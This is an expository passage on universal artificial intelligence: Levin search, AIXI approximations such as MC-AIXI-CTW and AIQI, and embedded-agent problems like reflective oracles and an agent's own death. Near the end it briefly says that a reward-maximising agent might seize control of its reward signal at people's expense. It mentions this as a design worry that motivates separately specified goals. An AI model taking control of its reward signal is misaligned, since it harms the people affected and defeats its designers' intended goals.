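In 1973 Leonid Levin described a general method for solving problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding the factors of a number may be very hard, but multiplying them quickly confirms that they are right. The method, called Levin search, runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program of l bits a fraction 2^−l of the computing time. It checks every answer the programs print and stops at the first correct one. Nobody has to know in advance which program will work, and a program that never halts wastes only its own share of the time.

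If an l-bit program can find and check the answer in t seconds, Levin search takes at most 2^l × t seconds. For a program that needs one second, this limit is about 12 days if the program is 20 bits long and about 35,000 years if it is 40 bits long.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced this multiplying factor to 5. His algorithm spends a tenth of its time searching all possible proofs for one that shows that another program solves the same problem within a stated time. It spends another tenth calculating those time limits, and the rest running the fastest program found so far. On large enough problems, it is at most about five times slower than the best program with a suitable proof. But it also needs a fixed amount of time to find the proof, and this doubles with every extra bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the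 bound on this time is more than 10^300 steps. Hutter calls such constants "tremendous" and suggests reading the paper as a warning about mathematical notation that hides them.

Levin search can't directly choose actions for an agent, because there is no quick way to check that an action was the best one. Hutter's time-limited agent, AIXItl, uses proofs instead. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to earn. A program could get its action chosen by overstating this estimate, so AIXItl accepts only programs that it can prove never do so. In every cycle, it runs the accepted programs of up to l bits for up to t steps each and takes the action with the highest estimate.

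In his 2000 paper, Hutter put the computation time at 2^l × t steps per cycle, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the number of steps each program may run. A limit of 100 bits, enough for about 12 characters of ordinary text, allows roughly 10^30 programs. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would take about 40,000 years to choose one action, even if each program ran for only one operation. If each program ran for 1,000 steps and the agent had to act once a second, the same machine could handle programs of up to about 50 bits, or six characters.

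Search over programs can still work when the solution is very short in the chosen language. In 2004 Jürgen Schmidhuber published an extension of Levin search that stores its solutions so that later programs can reuse them. After learning a simpler task with symmetrical strings, it found a program that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs, which takes more than a billion moves. The program was short because it was recursive and Schmidhuber had given the search a language with suitable basic instructions.

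### The speed prior and the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's speed prior, which he published in 2002, gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. His reasoning was that whatever process generates our observations probably has limited computing resources too. In a simplified version that Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter analysed in 2016, a program that needs l bits and t steps gets the weight

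2^(−l) / t

Suppose one program has 20 bits and takes 2^40 steps (about a trillion) to produce the data, and another has 50 bits and takes 2^10 steps (about a thousand). Solomonoff's prior makes the shorter program about a billion times more probable, but the speed prior gives both a weight of 2^−60.

A speed prior makes prediction computable because very slow programs can contribute only a tiny amount, so the calculation can stop once the remaining contributions are too small to matter. But Filan and colleagues could guarantee only that the calculation finishes in doubly exponential time, and they proved that no polynomial-time program can do the calculation. *From AGI to ASI* still calls speed-prior versions of AIXI impractical.

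Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, is a design for a program that rewrites itself. It starts with any ordinary program for its task and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, code, goal and known facts about its environment. While the ordinary program runs, a second part searches for a proof that some change to the code would bring more expected reward than continuing to search for proofs. If it finds one, the machine makes the change. The proof searcher is part of the code, so the machine can rewrite that too.

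Any change the machine makes is therefore an improvement, provided that the axioms are true. The machine also can't accept a small gain that blocks a larger one, since the proof must account for the better changes the machine might have found by searching longer. This requirement also makes the proofs hard to find. A programmer can test whether a new version of a chess program wins more games, but proving that the new version will earn more reward over the rest of the machine's life requires a formal theory of its opponents, its hardware and its own future decisions. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some useful changes may have no proof.

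Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published work towards an implementation in 2011, but nobody has built a full Gödel machine that makes useful changes in a realistic environment. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, borrows the name but replaces proofs with tests, which don't provide the guarantee that defined Schmidhuber's design. A language model proposes changes to the code of a programming assistant, and the system keeps the variants that still work so that later ones can build on them. The assistant's score on a benchmark of software repairs rose from 20 to 50 per cent, though the language model did not change.

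### How MC-AIXI-CTW predicts

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) presented what they called the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. The team included Hutter and David Silver, who later led DeepMind's AlphaGo project. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, kept both halves of the AIXI formula, prediction and planning, but replaced each with an approximation that a workstation could calculate. It used context tree weighting (CTW) for prediction and Monte Carlo (MC) methods for planning.

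Context tree weighting comes from data compression, where Frans Willems and colleagues introduced it in 1995. It predicts one bit at a time, and its hypotheses are trees of questions about the most recent bits. The simplest tree asks nothing and uses the overall frequencies of 0 and 1. A tree with one question asks what the last bit was and keeps separate counts for the two answers. Larger trees look further back, and may do so in some situations but not others. After a zeros and b ones in a given situation, a tree gives the next bit a probability of

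(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

of being 1. This is the Jeffreys rule that gave the same numbers as NARS in an earlier section. The prior probability of a tree is 2 raised to minus the number of bits needed to describe its shape, so simpler trees start with more weight, as in Solomonoff induction.

Suppose the data so far are 0101010, the first bit serves only as context, and a tree can branch on at most one previous bit. Then there are two possible trees.

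| Tree | Prior | Probability it gave to the last six bits | Posterior | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 1/2 | 5/1024 | 1/21 | 1/2 |
| Asks about the last bit | 1/2 | 25/256 | 20/21 | 7/8 |

The mixture gives the next bit a probability of 6/7, or about 86 per cent, of being 1.

With up to five previous bits there are already 458,330 trees, and the number roughly squares with each further bit. Context tree weighting still calculates the exact mixture, because the trees share their parts. It stores a single full tree and works upwards from the bottom, using the formula

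P = ½ × P_own + ½ × P₀ × P₁

at every branching point. P_own is the probability of the data there if the questions stop, and P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities from the two branches if they continue. A new bit affects only one path through the tree, so a predictor that looks back 96 bits updates 97 points per bit instead of an astronomical number of trees.

To use this for an agent, Veness and colleagues encode each action, observation and reward as bits. The trees can use past actions to make predictions, but they never predict actions, since the agent chooses them. Each bit of the next observation and reward has its own tree, which helps the agent distinguish, for example, a bit that indicates a wall from one that indicates food.

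### How it plans

An exact search through possible futures would be infeasible even with this simpler predictor. In the version of Pac-Man used to test the agent, one cycle takes 26 bits to encode, so a search four cycles ahead could have up to 2^104 branches, or about 2 × 10^31. The agent uses Monte Carlo tree search to sample only a few hundred of them.

Each sample starts from the present situation. The agent follows the part of the tree it has already built, choosing actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried, while the predictor draws responses at random according to their probability. When the agent reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new point and finishes the sample with random actions. It then uses the total reward to update the average at every point it passed through. Promising actions get more samples, and with enough samples the averages converge to the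 values of the full search. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

In principle the agent, like AIXI, explores without a separate rule, because it updates its predictor along each imagined path. Built-in exploration is one of the main attractions of AIXI's single formula, but in the approximation it would work only with far more computation or a very short horizon, so Veness and colleagues made the agent act at random some of the time. In Pac-Man, the share of random actions fell from almost all at first to 37 per cent after 100,000 cycles and 8 per cent after 250,000.

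### Results on small games

The agent came close to the best possible play in eight small games. The table shows how much experience and computing time the agent needed during testing.

| Game | What the agent must do | Cycles of experience | Sampled futures per move | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | Find one of four cells without seeing where it is | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | Find cheese when different cells look alike | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
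| Tiger | Listen before opening one of two doors | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | The same, but listen while sitting and stand up to open a door | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Find a corner without seeing anything | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Noughts and crosses | Beat an opponent that moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
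| Kuhn poker | Play poker with three cards against an optimal opponent | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

In Tiger, one door hides gold worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger that takes away 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door at random loses 45 points on average, and opening the one indicated by a single report still loses 6.5. Two reports that agree are right 97 per cent of the time, and opening the door they indicate gains about 6.7 points on average. The agent has to learn all of this from experience, including that it should listen at least twice before opening a door.

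MC-AIXI-CTW needed a lot of experience for such simple games. In noughts and crosses it needed half a million cycles, even though it received an immediate penalty for illegal moves. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter had described how AIXI might learn chess from rewards alone. It would quickly learn the legal moves from immediate penalties, then which positions lead to defeat, and finally how to win. He thought this would probably be too slow in practice, and suggested showing the agent example games.

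Veness and colleagues compared their agent with two others that also learn from a history of observations. U-Tree, from 1996, builds a single tree of questions, adding one when it appears to improve predictions of reward. Active-LZ, from 2010, predicts with a method derived from the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as both in every game where they could run. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and couldn't be run on noughts and crosses because it has to list every possible observation in every cycle. U-Tree did well in most games but became too slow for long runs. The comparison was not independent, because Veness and colleagues programmed both of the other agents themselves and had to make many decisions about U-Tree, which had no public version.

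Most of the success came from prediction. When the team replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that only averages the results of random games after each possible first move, the results hardly changed in six of the eight games. The average reward fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors and from 3.97 to −0.97 in extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen, stand up and open a door in the right order.

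The hardest test was Pac-Man with most of the screen hidden. The agent had to eat food in a 17-by-17 maze while avoiding four ghosts, but it could sense only nearby walls, the smell of food, and food or ghosts in a direct line. The game has about 10^60 possible situations, and nobody knows the best strategy. The agent played better with more experience and when it sampled more possible futures. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them harmless. It sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view.

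### What the short memory gives up

For Pac-Man, the trees used only the last 96 bits of history. Each cycle took 26 bits, so the agent could remember fewer than four moves, which may be why it got lost in empty corridors. It could never learn a rule such as "the door opens ten moves after you press the switch", although a very short program can express it. A longer memory allows such rules but requires much more experience, because the agent has to learn separately what happens after each new combination of past bits.

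The agent therefore has weaker guarantees than AIXI. Veness and colleagues prove that its predictions converge quickly if the environment's rules never change and the next observation depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles. If the agent can also recover from every mistake, it can approach the best possible average reward. These are mostly the standard assumptions that AIXI was meant to avoid. Veness and colleagues also concede that the agent could not realistically handle images or sound from the real world.

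Some parts of the project proved useful elsewhere. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind used a successor to context tree weighting to estimate how unfamiliar a game screen was, and gave a neural-network agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where rewards are rare, the agent explored 15 rooms with this bonus and two without it. This was an advance, but AIXI's formula was supposed to make such additions unnecessary.

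### AIXI and its variants in a maze

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reports experiments on AIXI and describes those with MC-AIXI-CTW, six years earlier, as the only other substantial ones. It presents AIXIjs, an open-source program that runs AIXI and several variants in small mazes. The agent loses 1 point for an empty square and 10 for a wall, and hidden dispensers sometimes give it 100. It senses only the walls around it, so it has to decide whether to stay at a dispenser or look for one that gives points more often.

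A mixture over all possible mazes was infeasible, because even a 6-by-6 maze with two kinds of square has 2^36 layouts, or about 70 billion. Aslanides and colleagues therefore gave some agents the whole layout except the dispenser's location, which leaves 36 hypotheses in a maze of that size. Other agents learned about each square separately, but they too were given in advance the grid structure of the world and the kinds of square it could contain.

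Aslanides and colleagues compared agents that seek knowledge instead of reward by placing them in a maze with a source of random noise near the start. Two of the agents value any improbable observation, and they stayed by the noise. Another agent, which values only observations that change its beliefs, ignored the noise and explored the maze. The experiment confirmed what the agents' definitions imply and helps explain how they differ. It provides little evidence about whether any of them could scale, and Aslanides and colleagues state that the algorithms are models of rational behaviour, not practical designs.

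### Agents that predict their own success

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), by Elliot Catt and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, describes Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI without the planner. Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions as well as the environment. For each action, it estimates the reward from taking it now and then behaving as it usually does, and it chooses the action with the highest estimate. Choosing a better action also changes its later predictions about itself, so its behaviour can improve step by step without a search through all possible plans.

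Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, note that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They prove without these assumptions that a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random ends up close to optimal. They also introduce an agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), that has no model of the environment. It predicts how much reward each available action will lead to, rather than what it will see next, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Practical methods such as Q-learning also work this way, but the earlier universal agents with optimality proofs all used a model of the environment.

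AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture over ways to predict the total reward for the next H cycles. This total isn't available until those cycles have passed, so Kim and Lee use N separate predictors that take turns, each making a prediction every N cycles. Since N is at least H, each predictor receives the outcome of its last prediction before making the next one.

They prove that AIQI's expected future reward will, with probability one, eventually stay within any chosen margin ε of the best possible. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9 per cycle, the agent meets their conditions if it looks 66 cycles ahead, rounds totals down to the nearest thousandth, uses 104 predictors and takes one action in a thousand at random. They do not prove how long the agent takes to get within the margin. The agent also never stops acting at random, so it has the problem that Cohen and colleagues identified. If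 one of four actions is fatal and the agent takes it only when acting at random, it has about an 8 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 cycles.

The proof also requires the mixture to contain a correct hypothesis about the agent's future rewards. These rewards depend on the agent's later choices, which depend on the mixture, so the hypotheses must be able to describe the agent itself. Kim and Lee point to a known mathematical solution, but it uses an idealised oracle that no computer could fully implement.

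AIQI can also draw the wrong conclusion from another agent's experience, as a simplified version of one of their proofs shows. Suppose one route always gives a reward of 0.2, and a harder route gives 1 if the agent makes no mistakes and 0 otherwise. An earlier, error-prone agent completed the harder route one time in ten, so its average reward there was 0.1. AIQI would learn that the harder route is worth 0.1 and choose the other one. AIXI would work out the rules from the same record, complete the harder route and get 1.

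Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI, which uses context tree weighting, against MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4-by-4 grid. Over eight runs per game, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time because it doesn't simulate possible futures. To keep the run time manageable, they reduced the number of futures that MC-AIXI-CTW sampled in the grid to 40 per move and stopped it after 10,000 cycles in every game, while AIQI ran for 100,000. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with far more computation. AIQI is therefore more efficient on these games, but Veness and colleagues had already used all three 15 years earlier.

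### Compressing one puzzle at a time

CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University released in 2025, applies the idea of finding the shortest description to the coloured grid puzzles of the first ARC test. For each puzzle, it starts with a randomly initialised neural network of about 76,000 parameters that has not been trained on any other puzzle. It then trains the network to reproduce the example grids while minimising the information needed to specify them. The missing answer is part of the same set of grids, so the network fills it in as it learns to describe the rest.

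If every example turns a red shape blue, for instance, describing the rule once takes less information than listing the colour of every square. A network that has learned the rule will also apply it to the last grid. The method keeps the network's structure fixed and searches over its parameters and inputs instead of over programs. This makes the calculation manageable, at about 20 minutes per puzzle on a home graphics card.

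CompressARC solved 34 per cent of the easier public set in the first version of the test and 20 per cent of the harder one. On the second version it solved only about 4 per cent. The ARC Prize judges gave it third place among the papers entered in 2025. Because it has no pretraining, unlike the language models that score far higher, it is unusually clear evidence that compression alone can find some abstract rules from two or three examples. The network's design also helps, since Liao and Gu built in the assumption that rotating a grid or exchanging its colours usually leaves the underlying rule intact.

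### Bayesian programs for handwriting

Other Bayesian designs come from cognitive science and are not meant to cover all computable worlds. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum described Bayesian program learning, a method for learning a handwritten character from one example. Its hypotheses are small programs for drawing a character, which specify the strokes, their order and how they join.

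Before the test, the system was trained on characters from 30 alphabets, which gave it a prior over common strokes and joins. Given a new character, it generates several drawing programs, each describing a way someone might have drawn it, and scores each program by its prior probability and how well it reproduces the image. To decide whether another image shows the same character, it estimates how likely those programs are to produce that image, allowing for natural variation in handwriting.

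In the main test, people and programs saw one new character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. The system made errors 3.3 per cent of the time, people 4.5 per cent, and the best neural network in the comparison 8 per cent. The system could also draw new examples, which human judges could barely distinguish from characters that people had drawn.

Three years later, Lake and colleagues reviewed what other groups had done with the same data. Neural networks had made notable progress on recognition, but often on easier versions of the test, and there had been less progress on drawing and inventing characters. This supports their claim that a good set of hypotheses can replace a large amount of data. But they had to supply the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes. Their program could not learn to recognise a face or play noughts and crosses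 unless someone designed a new family of hypotheses for each.

### Active inference and AXIOM

Active inference began as a theory of the brain. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that perception and action both reduce a quantity called free energy. For an agent with beliefs q about the hidden state s of the world, after an observation o, it is

F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − log p(o)

KL measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the true Bayesian posterior, and is zero only when they match. The other term is the log loss of the observation under the agent's model. Changing q to reduce F therefore approximates Bayesian inference, which is useful when calculating the exact posterior takes too much computation.

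An active inference agent chooses actions by comparing the expected results of different plans. A plan scores well if it is likely to lead to observations the agent prefers, and also if it is likely to reduce the agent's uncertainty. AIXI values information only for the reward it may bring later, whereas active inference counts it separately. Counting it separately may help an agent with a short planning horizon, which can't look far enough ahead to see how the information will be useful.

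In 2025 the company VERSES published AXIOM, a game-playing system based on this approach. It has four main parts, none of which is a deep neural network. One divides the screen into objects, and another sorts them into types by colour and shape. A third describes simple patterns of motion, such as falling or moving left at a steady speed. The last learns when each pattern applies, for example that a ball reverses direction when it touches a bat. AXIOM adds a new pattern when no existing one explains an observation well, and occasionally merges patterns that don't need to be separate.

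VERSES tested AXIOM on ten simple arcade games, with 10,000 steps of practice in each. AXIOM did as well as or better than two strong deep-learning agents, DreamerV3 and BBF, in nearly all of them, with far fewer parameters. Both of those agents were developed for longer training and more varied games. VERSES also designed the ten games, which show a few plainly coloured objects on an empty background and so fit AXIOM's assumptions closely. The results are good evidence that an agent learns quickly in such games when it is built on the assumption that the world consists of moving objects. They don't show that AXIOM could find the objects in a cluttered photograph, and the comparison would be more convincing if an outside group had chosen the games.

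### What it means to approximate AIXI

Veness and colleagues compare AIXI with minimax, the principle of choosing the move whose worst outcome is best, which chess programmers used as an ideal to approximate. MC-AIXI-CTW is the best evidence that AIXI can be used the same way. Its designers started from AIXI's formula, replaced the programs with trees and the full search with sampling, and could still prove something about the result. They also suggested extensions, including trees that branch on richer questions, combinations of several mixtures, and more processors. On this view, the small games were a reasonable start, and the agent's steady improvement with more computation was promising.

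A sceptic can reply that almost any agent fits the description. A chess program is AIXI with a short horizon and a single hypothesis, the rules of chess, and a thermostat is AIXI with one hypothesis and a horizon of a few minutes. If both count as approximations, the label doesn't help to explain why one system works and another fails, or help an engineer decide what to do next. Hutter made a similar point about the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of towns. An ideal agent that knows the distances would give the answer immediately, because its formula includes a search through every route. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10^16 routes. Hutter wrote in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that without an efficient approximation, "we have not contributed anything to a solution".

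Calling a system an approximation of AIXI is informative if someone can say how far the system is from AIXI and what would bring it closer. AIXItl meets this standard, because raising its limits on length and time lets it consider more programs, but nobody can run it with useful limits. MC-AIXI-CTW meets it in a weaker sense, because its theorems compare it with the best predictor among its own trees but don't estimate the gap between that predictor and AIXI. Bayesian program learning and AXIOM owe their success to Bayesian inference, but their designers didn't need AIXI's formula to build them. CompressARC is closer to the theory because it minimises description length, though it doesn't choose actions.

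This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that Bayesian designs are bound to fail. They can learn from very little data when someone gives them suitable hypotheses about, for example, pen strokes, moving objects or the symmetries of a grid. AIXI was meant to handle every task with one set of hypotheses, all computable worlds, but each of these working systems had to abandon that set.

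## Whether the theory fits an agent that is part of its world

AIXI sends actions to its environment and receives observations and rewards, and nothing else passes between them. A real agent is a physical object inside the world it acts on. Its computer uses electricity and can break, and other agents can study it or tamper with it. Researchers call this kind of agent an embedded agent.

AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program can calculate what AIXI would do, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. This affects how AIXI treats its own hardware and how well it can predict other agents like itself.

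### The anvil

Suppose a robot runs an approximation of AIXI and gets a reward for releasing an anvil that hangs over its own computer. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes the robot's actions as input and would keep accepting them after the anvil fell. The robot chooses its actions outside these programs, so no hypothesis represents the fact that the robot will be unable to choose actions once its computer is crushed. It may therefore release the anvil for the reward and destroy itself.

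The example slightly understates what AIXI can do, because AIXI can predict the loss of reward without representing its own destruction as the cause. If the robot has seen an anvil crush another robot's camera and cables, a program that simulates the physics may predict that its own cables would carry no reward after a similar accident. AIXI could then avoid the anvil as it would avoid any other source of permanent zero reward. But it can't learn this by trial and error, because a robot crushed by the anvil can't use the result.

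Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that AIXI would fail once it had learned physics. It would find that the computer running it already explained all its actions, conclude that its choices made no difference, and then base them on far-fetched worlds in which they did. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student who works with Hutter on AIXI, replies that AIXI receives its own actions as input, so it doesn't need a physical explanation for them.

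AIXI does need an extension if the robot's body sometimes does something other than what AIXI chose. For example, a knock on the computer might make the robot's arm jerk. An agent that observes the arm's actual movements can learn that damage to the computer reduces its control, and protect the computer for that reason. Wyeth thinks a small extension of this kind may be enough for a practical agent. He points out that people believed in a separate soul for thousands of years and still avoided injury, partly because they feel pain. His argument is plausible for small injuries that give warning of larger ones, but it helps less with a danger that gives no warning, such as the first anvil to fall on the computer.

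### Two AIXIs in a repeated game

Solomonoff's guarantee requires the true source to be among the hypotheses. Game theorists call the corresponding condition a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if every player in a repeated game has a grain of truth about the others, the players learn to predict one another. They also end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by being the only one to change strategy.

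A simple game shows why the condition is hard to meet. In each round, two players show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each believes the other will show the same side in every round. The first player then does best by copying the second's last move, and the second does best by showing the opposite of the first's last move. If the first starts with heads and the second with tails, the first switches to tails in the next round, which the second had considered impossible.

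Adding "copies my last move" to the second player's list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. The best reply to a copier is to switch sides every round, and the first player's list doesn't include a player who does that. If that player is added, the first player's best strategy changes, and the second player's list may not include the new strategy. To solve this, both players need lists that already contain the best strategies for players with those lists.

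Two AIXIs playing each other have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Each considers every computable opponent, but the best reply to all of them together is incomputable, so neither AIXI is among the opponents the other considers. They might still play well, but Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### A world that runs the agent's program

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary between agent and environment in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). The environment runs the agent's program and can change it at any step, and a falling anvil counts as one such change. The designer chooses only the first program, whose length is limited. The best choice is the program with the highest expected utility, given a prior over how the environment might run and change it.

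This approach resembles bounded optimality, except that the world itself is the machine. It handles the anvil correctly but leaves the designer to search through the programs and supply the prior. Wyeth also objects that the best program might not be an agent in any useful sense. He argues that if the world reacts to details of the code as well as to what the code does, choosing a program becomes an engineering problem about that particular world.

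### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way for AIXI-like agents to reason about one another. They gave every program access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A program can use the oracle to check whether the probability that a program M prints 1 is greater than a given number. M may consult the same oracle, so the oracle's answers can affect what M prints and must be consistent with that effect.

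Such an oracle would be wrong about some programs if it always gave the same answer to the same question. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would never print 1, and always answering no would be wrong because the program would always print 1.

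The oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and the random answer is allowed. If the program asks about 0.7 instead, the oracle has to say no 70 per cent of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently, with a fixed-point argument like the one John Nash used to show that every finite game has an equilibrium.

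An agent can find any probability it needs by asking the oracle yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining range. Ten questions locate the probability to within about a thousandth. A version of AIXI that plans this way is a program with access to the oracle, and so are other agents of the same kind. If its hypotheses include every program with access to the oracle, they include worlds that contain these agents.

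Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They showed that the oracle can be limit-computable. They also proved that agents that explore by Thompson sampling come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know the rules at the start. Agents that simply maximise expected reward, as AIXI does, lack this guarantee because a dogmatic prior can stop them from exploring.

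The oracle has one arbitrary feature. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must assign a fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5 to the program printing 1, but the theory doesn't determine which.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues, mostly at Google, puts the agent inside each hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a single program that generates both the agent's actions and the responses to them. The agent keeps a Bayesian mixture over universes and updates it on both its own actions and its observations. To choose an action, it calculates how much reward to expect given that it takes each possible action.

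This matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. An agent gives a probability of 0.6 to facing an exact copy of itself, and 0.4 to facing an unrelated player who cooperates half the time. Suppose also that its own move doesn't change these odds. A copy will make the same move as the agent, so the expected rewards are

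cooperate: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4

defect: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8

The agent cooperates, and would do so whenever the probability that the other player is its copy was above 3/7. Under classical game theory, it should defect even if the other player is certain to be a copy, because its choice doesn't cause the other's and defecting gives it a higher payoff whichever move the other makes.

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about which answer is rational. Evidential decision theory treats one's own action as evidence about the world, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory, partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it fits models that predict actions and observations together. Their results therefore show what agents of this kind would do, but don't settle whether doing it is rational.

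The universal prior may lead an agent to expect to meet others like itself. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, describing a universe with two copies of it takes only slightly more, because the program can reuse the description. Describing a universe with two particular unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits. The prior therefore gives more weight to the pair of copies than to that particular unrelated pair. The paper proves that, for any reference machine, the prior links agents to their environments in some universes, and that this link can be arbitrarily strong.

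The paper uses reflective oracles to get a grain of truth, and also introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This inductor is a mixture over programs that can query the inductor's own predictions. It excludes computations that never finish instead of assigning their probability arbitrarily. But all agents that use it must have the same prior, and they can query it only a limited number of times for each action. This limit prevents them from planning over an infinite future, though they can approximate it by looking further ahead as they age.

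With either device, agents learn to predict themselves and one another, and settle into what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent then does what is best according to its own beliefs, and what it observes almost never contradicts those beliefs. This is a weak guarantee, because the paper also proves that in general environments any set of fixed strategies can be such an equilibrium, given suitably dogmatic beliefs. An embedded agent may even treat departing from its own habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

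The results also assume that the mixture gives every possible history some probability, since otherwise the agent can't work out what would follow from an action it is certain not to take. They further assume that the agent plans far enough ahead. For any fixed number of planning steps, Meulemans and colleagues construct a reference machine and an environment in which the agent never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs. The same construction also applies to Self-AIXI and refutes its designers' conjecture that such failures would occur only in exotic cases.

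### Death, and goals other than reward

AIXI's mixture loses some probability when programs stop producing output. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter interpreted this missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, and treated death as a state with zero reward forever.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, gives an example with two actions. The safe one brings a reward of 1 per cycle. The dangerous one brings 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards count for 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the dangerous one is worth

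2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The agent therefore prefers safety. But subtracting 3 from every reward reverses the preference, although it would make no difference to an agent that couldn't die. The safe action then brings −2 per cycle and is worth −2 in total, while the dangerous one is worth −1/3. An agent with negative rewards can gain by dying, so a designer who represents death this way has to choose the zero point of the reward scale carefully.

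Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's real chance of death. A program may stop producing output for reasons unrelated to the agent's death, such as getting stuck in a loop. They propose that the missing probability can equally well represent ignorance, since the hypothesis has stopped predicting. They then use the Choquet integral, a rule from the theory of imprecise probability that in effect assumes the worst possible continuation. For ordinary non-negative rewards, this gives the same values as treating death as zero reward.

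The two interpretations of the missing probability can give a plan different values when the agent has another goal. Suppose an agent wants a hospital to open. Its hypotheses give a probability of 0.7 to futures in which the hospital opens, and the remaining 0.3 is missing. If the missing part means the agent's death, the designer might value it at 0.8, because other people would probably finish the work. The plan is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. If the missing part means ignorance, it is valued by the worst continuation, in which the hospital never opens, and the plan is worth 0.7.

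The paper extends AIXI to goals of this kind. It proves that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function, which roughly means one where events in the very distant future hardly matter. Some goals fail this condition. For example, if pressing a button in cycle n is worth 1 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth nothing, then no policy is best, because the agent always does better by waiting one more cycle but gets nothing if it waits forever.

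Wyeth and Hutter want this flexibility partly because an agent that maximises reward might seize control of the reward signal at people's expense. Their extension lets someone specify the goal as a separate part of the design. Wyeth acknowledges that choosing a goal that matches human values is still about as hard as the whole problem of making AI act as people want.

### Wyeth's retreat

Wyeth originally said his replies to AIXI's critics rebutted almost all their criticisms, but later called that a drastic overstatement. He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly right, but that nobody has made them precise enough to show where the theory fails.

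Nate Soares criticized AIXI by imagining a negotiator who can read the agent's code and might make a deal only if the agent runs a certain computation internally. AIXI has no way to represent that its own thoughts affect the outcome. Wyeth replies that such situations hardly ever occur, and that people would do no better if a doctor offered a cure only to patients whose brain scans showed a particular pattern. He suggests giving a practical agent a mental workspace, so that choosing what to think about becomes one of its actions. This seems a reasonable fix, but it moves part of the agent into its environment, which is what the critics say the theory should do.

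He concedes more on self-improvement. AIXI learns but never rewrites its code, because an agent that is already optimal has nothing to improve. The original model therefore does not describe a machine that improves itself.

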